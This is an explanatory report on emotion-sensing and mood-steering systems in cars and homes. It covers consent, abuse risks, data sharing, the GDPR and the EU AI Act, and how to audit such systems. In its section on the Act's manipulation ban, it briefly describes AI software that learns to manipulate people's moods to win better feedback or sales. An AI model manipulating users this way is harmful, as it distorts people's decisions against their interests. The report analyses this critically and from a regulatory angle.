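People's stated willingness to share emotion data varies widely depending on who is asked and how. In *What If Your Car Would Care?*, 65 owners of premium cars in Germany and China tried 20 emotion-related features in a parked car. Before and after the trial, researchers from BMW and several universities asked them whether they would share their emotion data if it added value to the car's interface. Agreement rose from 84% to 91% in Germany and from 79% to 82% in China. With 32 participants in Germany and 33 in China, the net increase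 was three people.

The question assumed that the feature would be useful, and all the participants owned cars. They rated a display of passengers' emotional states as more paternalistic than almost any other feature, although many of the Chinese participants thought it would help them look after their passengers.

People who haven't just tried a demonstration are warier. *Feeling unheard* (2025), from the University of Michigan School of Information, reports a survey of nearly 600 people in the United States. Their comfort with emotion-sensing AI was low in all 11 settings, which included cars and children's toys. They were somewhat more comfortable with software that detects happiness or surprise, but a car designed to calm its driver has to detect stress and anger.

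*On manipulation by emotional AI* describes a representative survey of 2,068 UK adults. The survey asked whether they were comfortable with a toy that would read emotion in a child's voice and try to cheer up a sad child, and 38% said yes, 34% said no and 28% didn't know. But 68% were concerned about where the emotion data would go.

The wording probably affected both results. To agree with the statement about comfort, people also had to agree that the toy was fun and that they wished they'd had one, so someone who merely found it acceptable had no clear answer to give. The statement about data mentioned advertisers trying to sell the child more toys, which may have prompted the worry. Even so, the gap suggests that many people who would accept the toy would not accept its maker sharing the data it collected.

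What people accept also depends on what they know. Li and colleagues' interviewees worried more about cameras and microphones than about heart rate and breathing, but most didn't realise that bodily signals can reveal health conditions. Biometric Update's *Lip reading, emotion sensing, face biometrics vie for place* describes a research system that uses radar to estimate drivers' emotions from upper-body movements. Passengers might prefer it because it takes no pictures, but it still infers how someone feels, and they would find it harder to notice than a camera.

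### Settings that work for more than one person

Mood sensing should be off by default, because otherwise it will monitor people who have never heard of it and so can't have agreed to it. Fewer people will use it as a result. In a home, the owner can partly make up for this by having the lights work without the sensing, so that guests can still enjoy a lamp set to "relax".

Settings for each person require the system to identify anyone it is meant to leave out. A car that recognised the colleague's face in order to ignore it would be collecting more data about someone who had refused. It would be simpler to pause mood sensing whenever the seat sensors detect another person, until everyone has agreed. Li and colleagues suggest privacy modes linked to user accounts, like guest modes on a computer. These would suit two flatmates who share a car better than a colleague who needs one lift. At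 home, settings for each room are easier to understand, and bedrooms, bathrooms and a live-in carer's room can be left out altogether.

People also need to see when the system is sensing them. Berens and colleagues found that participants wanted emotion-aware cars to be both transparent and subtle. These goals can conflict, because a lighting change that nobody notices is subtle but not transparent. A small indicator that stays lit while the software is estimating emotion would be a reasonable compromise, but it shouldn't display the result. One of Li and colleagues' interviewees disliked fatigue alerts because passengers heard them too and felt able to judge the driver, and it would be worse if a car announced "You seem angry" in front of the commuter's colleague.

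Physically switching off a sensor is the clearest way to refuse it, but this is difficult in a car. *Understanding User Requirements for Creating Sensor-Powered Smart Car Cabins Through Retrofitting* (2026) quotes a driver whose voice assistant kept interrupting a call and who couldn't unplug it as they would at home. Another pointed out that returning an unwanted car sensor would mean returning the car. Covering the camera might also disable the drowsiness monitor. A software switch avoids that problem, but passengers have to trust that it works. The paper proposes sensors that people can attach and remove, which would cost more to design but would let anyone check that the sensor was gone.

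An off switch has to cover every sensor that feeds the emotion software. Turning off the microphone may not keep a conversation private. Biometric Update reports that Ford has filed a patent application for cameras that read occupants' lips when wind or other noise keeps the voice controls from working.

Processing data on the device limits how many companies receive it. TNW gives the example of Eve Home, a German company that avoids cloud storage, and warns that a bigger company that buys a start-up also gets the start-up's customer data. But even with local processing, if the system keeps a history of moods, whoever controls the main account may be able to read the other people's moods. A software update could also start sending the data off the device.

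How soon a system should delete data depends on what the data is for. The monthly message suggested earlier needs only a count of the commuter's journeys and a count of those on which the car labelled her "stressed". The car can delete pictures and sound within seconds, delete each label when the trip ends, and reset the totals every month. It doesn't need to record where or when she was stressed, or anything about her passengers. A system that learns which songs calm her has to keep more, so its maker should have to show that the learning justifies keeping the extra data.

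### When two people want different moods

*(Social) Trouble on the Road* (2023) recorded nine families on drives and found physical and psychological discomfort. A car can solve some conflicts by giving each seat its own heating or air vent, but everyone hears the music from the cabin speakers.

Suppose the commuter and her son each score three kinds of music out of 10.

| Music | Commuter | Son | Average | Lower score |
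|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow jazz | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Film soundtrack | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fast pop | 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

A system that maximises the average score plays jazz, which the boy hates. If they pick up a friend of his with the same tastes, the averages become 4.3 for jazz, 5 for the soundtrack and 5.7 for pop. The car would then switch to pop, the driver's least favourite, because the two children's scores outweigh hers. A system that maximises the lowest score plays the soundtrack in both cases, which nobody hates or loves.

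Both rules require data on how everyone feels, including people who may not have agreed to sensing, and both reward anyone who exaggerates. Taking turns requires no emotion data. The driver should be able to silence the music whenever she needs to concentrate, but safety doesn't give her the right to monitor or change the passengers' moods. In a home, the people in the room should normally have priority over someone using an app elsewhere.

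### Control by an abusive partner

Many of these settings are designed for homes where people can disagree safely. The New York Times interviewed more than 30 abuse victims, lawyers, shelter workers and emergency responders, and found that abusers had used phone apps to control thermostats, lights and locks remotely, according to a summary in CE Pro. Some victims said they felt as if they were going crazy. Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023), in *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail*, describe abusers using smart thermostats, hidden cameras and GPS trackers to spy on and harass partners.

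*Abuse Vectors* analysed web pages about such abuse and identified 32 devices that abusers had used. It groups the methods into covert spying, unauthorised access, repurposing a device and using it as intended. Intended use is the hardest to prevent with better security, because an abuser who owns the account doesn't need to break in.

These accounts concern ordinary connected devices, not emotion sensing. A mood-steering system could make such abuse worse by showing the abuser how someone feels and by giving the abuser an excuse for changing the lights ("the house does that by itself"). An email like the one Intel's imagined home sends to Cindy could show a controlling partner that someone was enjoying an evening without them.

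The law only partly protects people from abusers who control a home or car remotely. According to Legal Momentum, remotely changing a home's temperature or switching on its lights may not break a no-contact order, so advocates advise survivors to ask judges to include smart-home accounts in the order. The Markup's *Car tracking can enable domestic abuse* (2024) explains that someone with access to a car's app may be able to track the car, lock it or record video. California and New York now have laws meant to let survivors end an abuser's access to a connected car, according to IAPP's *New state laws protect abuse survivors from misuse of vehicle connectivity*. From January 2028, California's *SB 1394* will also require connected cars to show the people inside when someone outside has accessed the car's connected services or location.

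Anyone in the room or car should be able to stop a mood-steering system from sensing without entering a password, and nobody should be able to restart the sensing remotely. The system shouldn't notify the account holder when someone stops it, because that could put an abuse survivor in danger. Storing no mood history protects a frightened person better than showing every occupant a consent screen, since that person may press "yes" out of fear.

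### Where the data can go

The best-documented case of driver data reaching insurers involves General Motors, which has also filed patent applications for car cabins that try to change occupants' moods. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that GM used a misleading sign-up process for its OnStar services and sold data from millions of vehicles without drivers' proper consent. The data included precise locations and every instance of hard braking, speeding and late-night driving, according to Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Order Against GM and OnStar*. The FTC alleged that consumer reporting agencies included this data in reports that insurers used to set prices and refuse cover.

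The FTC's order against GM, finalised in January 2026, bans the company from giving location and driving-behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must also get consumers' express consent before collecting, using or sharing data from connected vehicles, with some exceptions, and let US consumers request copies of their data or its deletion. TechCrunch's *The FTC's data-sharing order against GM is finally settled* reports that GM asks for this consent at the dealership when someone buys the car. People who ride in the car later are not there to give or refuse consent.

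The FTC's account of the case doesn't mention emotion data, so the case shows only that a "stressed" label could take the same route. That is only partly reassuring, because hard braking is also one of the signals a car can use to infer emotion.

The Mozilla Foundation's *It's Official*, published in September 2023, reviewed the privacy practices of 25 car brands. Twenty-one said they could share personal data, 19 said they could sell it, and 14 said they could give it to governments or police on request. Only Renault and Dacia said that all drivers could have their data deleted. Subaru's policy treated passengers as having consented just by being in a car with connected services. Nissan's terms made owners promise to tell everyone in the car about the company's data practices.

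Mozilla mostly examined what companies' policies allowed, which may be more than the companies did, and some policies will have changed since 2023. It found that companies use the data to infer people's intelligence, abilities and interests. A policy that broad could easily cover moods, though the review did not study emotion sensing.

Doerfler and Stark warn that emotion data from cars could give police new pretexts for biased stops of Black and Hispanic drivers. The data might also become evidence in court. If the commuter hit another car, the other driver's lawyer could ask for a log labelling her "stressed" just before the crash. Most such labels from the detector described earlier would be wrong.

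Recordings can also protect people. A ride-hailing driver interviewed by Li and colleagues escaped a penalty because an audio recording showed that a passenger had asked for an illegal U-turn. Others could listen to that recording and judge for themselves. If a car deletes the video but keeps the label "stressed", nobody can check whether the label was right, so the car should delete the label too.

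### What data-protection law requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an emotion estimate is personal data if it relates to an identifiable person. Stricter rules apply to health data and to biometric data used to identify someone. The biometric rules cover the commuter's car recognising her face to load her settings, but not labelling her "stressed" without using her face to identify her. The EU AI Act defines biometric data more broadly.

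Whether the label is health data depends on what it reveals. A single "stressed" reading in traffic probably isn't, but six months of readings probably are if a company uses them to infer that she may be depressed. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can be sensitive even if it reveals protected information only indirectly. Under the GDPR, a company needs explicit consent to handle health data unless another listed exception applies. For ordinary personal data, consent is one of several legal grounds, but separate EU privacy rules often require it before a company reads data from a connected device, including a car.

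Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count, so getting into a car would not be valid consent to emotion sensing, even if the privacy policy says it is. An employee's consent is rarely free because refusing may have consequences, and the AI Act separately bans most emotion recognition at work. For online services offered directly to children, a parent must consent for a child under 16, though countries can lower that age to as little as 13. A parent could consent for her own child but not for the child's friend.

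The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities. A guest may therefore have no claim against a host who bought an emotion-sensing lamp, but the company that processes the data still has to comply. Systems that don't need to identify anyone are harder to regulate. *On manipulation by emotional AI* notes that the UK's data regulator has warned that some of them may fall outside data-protection law altogether. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, so buyers should ask sellers for legal advice that reflects any changes since then.

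American rules vary by state. Illinois requires companies to get a written release before they collect voiceprints or scans of face geometry, and lets individuals sue. It is unclear whether this covers a scan that estimates emotion without identifying anyone. A 2024 amendment limited the damages, and Biometric Update reported in 2026 that a federal appeals court had applied the limit to pending cases. Texas has a similar law, but only its attorney general can enforce it. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company infers from other data, so it could be more relevant to mood sensing than laws about face scans are.

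China requires separate consent for sensitive personal information, which includes biometric and health data and all data about children under 14. Its 2021 rules on automotive data encourage companies to process data inside the vehicle and to leave collection off at the start of each drive unless the driver chooses otherwise. This default is better than most, but it still lets the driver decide for the passengers. South Korea also requires separate consent for sensitive information. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, adds a duty to tell users about certain kinds of AI, but that duty does not include letting them refuse it.

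## Checking the system against the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also requires companies to tell people about emotion sensing but gives those people no right to refuse it. However, it bans some uses, and from December 2027 it will set conditions for selling the others. Most of its duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for purposes that aren't purely personal. The commuter's carmaker is a provider if it sells the mood software under its own name, even if a supplier wrote the code.

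### Does it infer emotions from the body?

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain each part of that definition. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will probably start from the guidelines.

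"Emotion" has a wide meaning in the Act, whose list includes happiness, anger, embarrassment and amusement. The Commission's examples add frustration and boredom. A company can't avoid the definition by saying its software detects an angry "attitude" instead of anger. But physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count. Jaguar Land Rover's research car would therefore fall outside the definition when it lowered the temperature for a yawning driver, but probably inside it when it chose calming colours for a stressed one.

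Stress isn't on the list, and a carmaker might argue that it is a physical state like fatigue. That argument is weak for the commuter's car, which estimates both how unpleasant her feeling is and how activated she is. It would be stronger for a device that reported only a raised heart rate.

Software that detects a smile isn't doing emotion recognition unless it concludes from the smile that the person is happy. The Commission's example of a system outside the definition is one that counts how often a broadcaster's newsreaders smile at the camera. A car rewarded for every smile it detects is harder to classify. Its maker could say that it only counts muscle movements, since it never produces the label "happy". However, the exclusion for visible expressions doesn't apply when software uses them to infer an emotion, and the designers' only reason to reward smiles is that they take them as a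 sign of a good mood.

Advertising can settle such cases. A system's legal purpose includes what the provider says about it in instructions, technical documents and sales material, as the European Commission explains in the draft's chapter on general principles. If a carmaker advertises lights that respond to the driver's mood, it would struggle to argue that the software doesn't detect moods. Writing the lighting rule by hand doesn't help either, because the detector that produces the label is still an AI system.

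The AI Act defines "biometric data" more broadly than the GDPR does, so images of the commuter's face count even if the software uses them only to label her "stressed" and not to identify her. The European Commission also counts voice, gait, eye movements, heartbeat, brain activity and the way someone types, but not the text they type.

| What the software uses | Biometric data under the Act? |
|---|---|
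| Face, tone of voice, heart rate, skin conductance | Yes |
| Rhythm of typing | Yes |
| Typed words | No |
| Songs chosen or skipped | Probably not |
| Words transcribed from speech | Probably not, if the software ignores how they sounded |
| Steering and braking | Unclear |

The last four rows show a large gap in the Act's coverage. A month of sad songs may reveal more about someone than one frown caught on camera, but a music service that uses those songs to infer that a listener is miserable probably isn't an emotion recognition system under the Act. A voice assistant could also fall outside the definition by turning speech into text and analysing only the words. The best untrained language model in the tests described earlier relied mostly on the words, so a company might avoid the definition this way with little loss of accuracy.

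It is unclear whether steering and braking data count as biometric. The Commission treats the distinctive way a person moves while performing a task as biometric, so a profile of how the commuter grips and turns the wheel might qualify, but a log showing that the car braked hard at 17:42 probably wouldn't.

A company can't create such a gap by splitting its product into separate programs. If one program scores the face, another combines the scores and a third picks the music, the Commission would assess them as a single system.

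Systems that infer emotion without biometric data avoid the Act's workplace ban, its high-risk class and its duty to tell people about emotion recognition. They are still covered by its ban on harmful manipulation, which applies to AI systems of every kind. The official reasons for singling out biometric data are that expressions vary between cultures, between situations and over time in one person, and that reading them is intrusive. Unreliability is a good reason to worry about faces in particular, but intrusiveness isn't, since someone may mind just as much if a company works out their mood from their messages.

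### Does it read a worker's emotions?

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, unless the purpose is medical or safety-related. The ban applies to companies that sell such systems and to employers and schools that use them. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) justifies the ban by citing the weak position of workers and students. The European Commission published the guidelines in February 2025, but the adopted version, C(2025) 5052, is dated 29 July 2025 and is the one to quote in a contract or complaint.

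The wording of the ban doesn't limit it to buildings, so it could apply to lorry drivers, taxi drivers and couriers, who work in their vehicles. If a delivery company bought the commuter's car for its couriers and left the mood features on, it would probably break the ban unless it could rely on the safety exception. Wanting to make the couriers happier wouldn't be enough to exempt the company, because the Commission's list of ways employers use emotion recognition includes well-being applications with that aim.

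The safety exception is the employer's best defence, since visibly angry or upset drivers crash far more often. But the system has to be intended for safety, and a feature sold as a way to make journeys more pleasant doesn't meet that condition. A system that detects rage and tells the driver to pull over fits the exception much better than one that adjusts the music all day. The employer would also need evidence that a car that detects emotions prevents crashes, and none of the experiments described earlier tested this.

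Employers also have lawful alternatives. The Commission says that software that detects a professional driver's fatigue and suggests a break isn't emotion recognition, and neither is a speed warning. If an employer does qualify for the exception, the system still counts as high-risk, and data-protection and employment law still apply.

Taxi passengers are in a different position from the driver. The European Commission lists call-centre software that infers customers' feelings from their voices as high-risk, which implies it isn't banned just because the customers are talking to someone at work. By the same reasoning, a taxi company could offer mood lighting that responds to passengers' emotions. It would have to make sure the system didn't also analyse the driver, which is easier with a camera facing the back seat than with a microphone that picks up everyone.

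Some cases remain doubtful:

- A self-employed driver who switches on the feature for his own benefit has no employer to protect him from, but he is still at work.
- If the commuter drives a company car, her employer chose it, although she isn't working on the way home. The employer could avoid the question by ordering the car without mood sensing, or by making sure that she controls it and that no data reaches the company.
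- A client's living room is a workplace for a carer. An agency that installs a mood-sensing lamp there would have trouble defending it. It is less clear what applies to a family that bought the lamp for itself.

A carmaker can't know how every buyer will use a car. The European Commission expects the provider of a general emotion-sensing system to exclude banned uses in its terms, explain the limits in its instructions and act if it learns of misuse. This applies especially to a provider that runs the system through its own platform, as makers of connected cars often do. A carmaker that activates mood sensing in 500 vans for a courier company would find it hard to claim it didn't know the system would be used on people at work.

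### Is it banned manipulation?

Article 5(1)(a) covers private cars and homes as well as workplaces, but a system breaks it only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market or into service, or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques are meant to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision the person wouldn't otherwise have made.
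4. This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm.

Several of the European Commission's examples are close to mood steering. One is a system that uses background audio or images to alter people's moods, for instance by making them more anxious, and so influences their behaviour enough to cause significant harm. The Commission calls this purposefully manipulative. Another is an online music platform that infers users' emotions and recommends songs to suit, while avoiding too many depressing ones. The Commission considers significant harm from this platform unlikely, so the ban does not cover it.

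In a third example, a company secretly infers shoppers' emotions to offer them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. The Commission calls this manipulation, but that alone doesn't make it illegal under Article 5, because the example comes from a passage that separates manipulation from lawful persuasion, and the ban also requires significant harm. In a fourth, a chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission accepts this because the discomfort is temporary and the benefit is lasting.

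The law is stricter than some of the philosophical accounts in two ways. It doesn't require anyone to intend the manipulation, so it can cover software that learned to manipulate people to get better feedback from them. But a provider can defend itself by showing that the behaviour was incidental and that it had taken suitable precautions. The ban can also cover techniques that people notice but can't resist, which may matter for slow music that calms a driver who would rather stay alert.

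The ban is also narrower because it protects decisions and behaviour, not moods. If dimmed lights calm the commuter and she does nothing differently, the ban doesn't apply, even if she would have preferred to stay angry.

### How much harm is significant?

The Act doesn't define significant harm. The European Commission tells regulators to consider how severe the harm is, how it builds up, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. Physical, psychological and financial harm all count, but bruises and temporary discomfort normally don't.

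If the car persuades the commuter to make 100 extra coffee stops a year at €5 each, she loses €500. Across 100,000 such drivers, the losses total €50 million. The number of people affected is relevant, but the Commission also says that the effect on individuals must be significant in each case. The carmaker could therefore make a lot of money from many small losses without reaching the threshold. The result might change if the car sold expensive loans instead of coffee.

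The melancholy playlist is harder to judge. The Commission cleared its hypothetical music platform partly because the platform avoided too many depressing songs, and a service that prolongs sadness to keep people listening does the opposite. Psychological harm can also build up over time. But a regulator would have to show that the playlist was likely to cause something like depression. That would be difficult, because the experiments on feeds described earlier found only small average effects on people's emotions over several weeks.

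The van that brightens its cabin to keep a tired courier working is the clearest violation, though probably not of the workplace ban on emotion recognition, because fatigue is a physical state. His employer might instead break Article 5(1)(a), because the light keeps him on the road without his knowing and a tired driver could kill someone. The employer would have to argue that the light didn't affect his decision to keep driving, or that it made him safe to drive.

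Article 5(1)(b) adds protection for people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm, but a regulator doesn't have to show that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission's examples include a system that uses emotion recognition to support people with mental disabilities and also manipulates them into buying products with unrealistic health claims. The commuter's son and listeners with dementia are in protected groups. The commuter isn't, because tiredness and stress aren't listed vulnerabilities. The Commission says loneliness isn't one either, though exploiting it could still break Article 5(1)(a).

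Critics consider the threshold too high. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the 2021 draft of the Act because harm can accumulate without any single event being serious enough to count. The Commission has partly addressed this by including cumulative effects, but it also wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly because violations carry the Act's highest fines.

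The best defence of the threshold is that other laws cover milder cases. EU consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive sales practices without requiring significant harm. A regulator only has to show that a practice is likely to make an average consumer make a purchasing decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Consumer law is therefore a much more promising way to challenge the coffee stop. The critics' objection is stronger for losses that don't involve money, such as a slightly worse mood on 200 evenings a year.

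### Is it high-risk?

Emotion recognition systems that the Act doesn't ban are generally high-risk, which means companies may sell them if they meet extra requirements. The European Commission's draft gives an example very close to a mood-steering product: a smartwatch that measures signals such as voice and heart rate, infers whether the wearer is sad, bored or happy, and suggests ways to feel better. The watch is high-risk even if only the wearer sees the results. Amazon's Halo, which judged energy and positivity from tone of voice, would probably have been high-risk too.

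The draft also lists systems that don't count as emotion recognition. One example is a car system that watches a driver's eyes, face and posture for drowsiness or sudden illness, then sounds an alert or stops the car. A mood detector would still count as emotion recognition, even if it used the same camera.

Article 6(3) lets providers exempt some systems that would otherwise be high-risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. A mood-steering system is unlikely to qualify, because the exemption doesn't cover profiling, meaning automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour. Estimating how the commuter feels is almost certainly profiling. A provider that claims the exemption anyway has to document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, where a buyer can look it up.

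The provider of a high-risk system has duties that relate directly to the checks in earlier sections. It must manage risks, control the quality of its training data, keep technical records, design the system so that people can oversee it, and state the system's accuracy in the instructions. But the Act sets no minimum accuracy for emotion recognition, and a provider could report how often the system agrees with strangers' judgements of people's emotions instead of with people's own accounts.

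These guidelines are still a draft. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded notes that national authorities had not issued their own guidance, so they may yet interpret the rules differently. A provider planning a product for 2028 should treat the smartwatch example as a strong hint.

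### Does it matter that the system is in a car?

The Act has a separate route to high-risk status for safety components of products such as cars, toys and lifts, if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. A component counts as a safety component if it is meant to prevent harm or if its failure would endanger people or property. Comfort isn't a safety function, according to the European Commission's draft chapter on such products.

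The chapter's examples help show whether a mood feature would count as a safety component. Lane assistance counts even if the carmaker sells it as a convenience, because sudden steering could cause a crash. Music recommendation software in a connected toy doesn't count, nor does an ordinary smart thermostat. Dimming cabin lights are closer to the toy software, unless a fault could dazzle the driver at night. A system that could take over some driving functions when it judged the driver unfit, as in one of GM's patent filings, would be closer to lane assistance.

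A comfort feature that isn't high-risk by this route is still subject to the Act's rules on emotion recognition. The commuter's car can be high-risk because it infers her feelings, even though a playlist failure puts nobody in danger. A thermostat that only learns a household's routine is unlikely to be high-risk, but one that infers the family's mood from their faces would be.

The Act leaves safety components in road vehicles mainly to vehicle-approval law, and most of its own requirements don't apply to them. A carmaker could therefore say that its software calms angry drivers to prevent crashes, and argue that the Act's ordinary high-risk duties don't apply. A regulator could reply that emotion recognition is high-risk on separate grounds. The final guidelines should cover systems that fit both descriptions, which the draft chapter doesn't discuss. Until then, a buyer who hears a safety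 claim should ask the carmaker which law it thinks applies and request the crash or driving data behind the claim.

### Is the high-risk class too wide?

Business groups have argued that the Act puts too heavy a burden on ordinary products. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the EU to pause the Act's main obligations for two years. The EU later postponed the high-risk rules for emotion recognition by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027.

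A manufacturer might object that the European Commission's draft puts a watch that suggests ways to cheer up in the same class as a police body camera that judges whether someone is about to become violent. A mistake by the camera could get someone hurt, while the watch may make an unwanted suggestion. A small company making a mood lamp may decide that the paperwork costs more than the lamp could earn.

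There are good reasons to keep home products in the class. They may run for years and observe guests and children, and their software has the same weaknesses as the software in a police camera. A rule based on the type of data is also easier to apply than one that requires judging the stakes of each product. But the rule may push companies to infer moods from messages and song choices instead, which would put their products outside the class without making them less intrusive. Lighter duties for systems that keep all data on the device and sell nothing would meet part of the industry's objection without leaving more products outside the class.

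### Who has to tell people?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) has required deployers of emotion recognition systems to inform everyone exposed to them. That includes children, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). People must get the information no later than their first exposure, in a clear and accessible form. A written notice, an icon or a spoken message may be enough, depending on the setting.

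The notice can be very short, because Article 50(3) requires a deployer to say that the system is operating but not why. Data-protection law requires the deployer to say more about the purpose. The commuter's colleague still wouldn't learn from a sticker reading "This car uses emotion recognition" that the lights had just dimmed because the software classified the driver as stressed. The sticker also wouldn't make an otherwise unlawful system lawful.

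The bigger problem is that a private owner isn't a deployer under the Act. When the commuter gives her colleague a lift in her own car, she is using the system for personal purposes and has no duty to tell him about it. The same is true of someone who invites friends into a living room with a mood-sensing lamp. Passengers and guests, who are the most likely to be unaware of the system, are therefore also the least likely to be told about it.

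One solution is to treat the carmaker as a deployer as well as a provider. The European Commission accepts that a company can be both, and says that a deployer is whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used. If the carmaker's servers receive the label "stressed" and select a paid suggestion, the carmaker is using the system for its own business, whatever the commuter is doing, and should have to inform everyone in the car. This argument is much weaker if the label never leaves the car and is used only to adjust her lights.

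One of the European Commission's examples supports this reading. In it, a pop-up tells players before a computer game starts that the game records their faces and captures their emotions. People mostly play games for fun, so the example makes little sense unless the company behind the game can be a deployer. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines describe an autistic person who uses an emotion recognition system privately and has no deployer duties. The two examples are compatible if the game company uses the emotion data for its own purposes and the other system serves only its user.

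The provider's high-risk duties will still apply to a system made for private use, even where nobody has a duty to inform people about it. A carmaker can also inform people without waiting for a court ruling, by building in the indicator light suggested earlier. The Act already requires the provider of a talking assistant to ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. That rule applies in private cars, but it doesn't require the provider to tell people that the assistant is also judging their mood.

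The European Commission counts any activity from which someone regularly gains an economic benefit as professional use. A person who rents out a holiday flat with a mood-sensing lamp would therefore have to tell the guests, and a taxi company with mood-sensing lights would have to tell its passengers. Systems built and used solely for scientific research are exempt, which should cover most simulator studies. A separate exemption for testing a product before its release doesn't extend to tests in real-world conditions, so a carmaker that tries out mood sensing on its customers' commutes can't rely on it.

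### Dates and fines

| Rule | Applies from | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on workplace emotion recognition and harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Duty to inform people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk duties for safety components | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

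The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A carmaker with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €3.5 billion for breaking a ban. Vehicle-approval law governs most safety components in cars, so the last row matters more for home devices.

The 2026 amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also added new bans that apply from 2 December 2026. The 2025 guidelines don't cover these bans, according to Latvia's central bank, so buyers can't rely on the guidelines for a complete list of what the Act forbids.

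Cars and home devices already on the market may stay outside the high-risk rules for years. Under the European Commission's draft, the rules cover a system sold before 2 August 2026 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The rules were originally due to start on that date, and a buyer should check whether the amendment that moved the start also moved the cutoff for existing systems. A software update that adds mood sensing to an older car would probably count as a significant change. Regular small updates to an existing detector are harder to judge, and a carmaker might prefer to describe a large update as several small ones.

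### The same car in private and fleet use

The commuter's car can change legal category when its owner changes, even if the software stays the same. The table applies the Act to several versions of the car. The classifications are interpretations, since no court has ruled on such a system.

| Version | Emotion recognition? | Banned? | High-risk from December 2027? | Who must inform people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
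| Her own car, which calms her | Yes | No | Yes | Possibly nobody |
| Her own car, with paid coffee suggestions | Yes | Probably not, because the harm is small | Yes | Arguably the carmaker |
| Music service that prolongs sadness, judging by song choices | Probably not | Only if significant harm is likely | Probably not | Nobody under Article 50(3) |
| Courier's van that calms stressed drivers | Yes | Yes, unless it is intended for safety | Yes, if the safety exception applies | The employer |
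| Courier's van that brightens when he is tired | Probably not | Probably, as harmful manipulation | Not as emotion recognition | Nobody under Article 50(3) |
| Taxi that senses only passengers | Yes | No | Yes | The taxi company |

A fleet manager who buys the commuter's model should have mood sensing disabled before any courier drives it, and get written confirmation that updates won't turn it back on. Drowsiness monitoring can stay on. If the manager wants to keep mood sensing for safety reasons, the company should record the danger it is meant to reduce, the evidence that it works, and why a fatigue monitor or speed warning wouldn't be enough.

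A private buyer has less to do, because the legal duties fall on the carmaker. The commuter can ask the carmaker whether it considers the car's software an emotion recognition system and, if not, which part of the definition it thinks the software doesn't meet. If the carmaker says the software detects only "driver state", she can compare that with the advertising. Anyone with grounds to think a system breaks the Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority, so her colleague could complain even though he doesn't own the car.

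## Auditing a system in use: a worked example

If the commuter's colleague complains, the authority will need to know how the car affects people in everyday driving. The carmaker's documents can't show this, but an outside auditor could test it with volunteers. Suppose 120 adults who own the commuter's model agree to take part. They know that the car may sense stress and may or may not act on it, and any passengers have agreed too. Drowsiness monitoring stays on throughout.

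### Sensing without acting

For two weeks the car labels each driver's state but changes nothing. On a random half of trips, once the driver has parked, it asks how stressed they felt at a randomly chosen point in the drive. It doesn't show its label before they answer, because some people would simply agree with it. The auditor can then calculate how often the alerts are right, as described earlier.

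As with music, the system should outperform a rule that uses only the time of day and no camera, such as one that labels everyone "stressed" between 5 and 6.30 p.m. on weekdays.

The auditor can also change something that shouldn't affect the result. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites an audit of two products that predict personality, Humantic AI and Crystal, whose results changed when testers altered details such as a résumé's file format. For a car, the auditor can replay a recorded trip with the picture slightly brighter. If the label changes from "stressed" to "neutral", the label depends on something other than the driver.

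### Why before-and-after results mislead

The carmaker may already have figures showing that stress falls after the lights dim, but these don't show that the lights caused the fall. The car dims the lights when its stress score is unusually high, and such scores tend to fall anyway, because stress passes and part of any extreme score is measurement error that won't repeat. Suppose one score has a correlation of 0.5 with the next. A driver who scores two standard deviations above her average will then, on average, score only one above it next time. In a before-and-after comparison, the lights would appear to have halved her excess stress even if they did nothing.

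*Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) shows how large this error can be. It reports a trial of StayWell, a 60-day text-message programme for adults in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned 1,121 people to three groups. In the first, software learned from people's daily mood ratings which mental health tips to send and when. The second group got random tips, and the third got only the daily mood question. Depression scores fell by 27% in the first group, 23% in the second and 24% in the third, and the differences were not statistically significant. A company that had tested only the first group could have advertised a 27% improvement.

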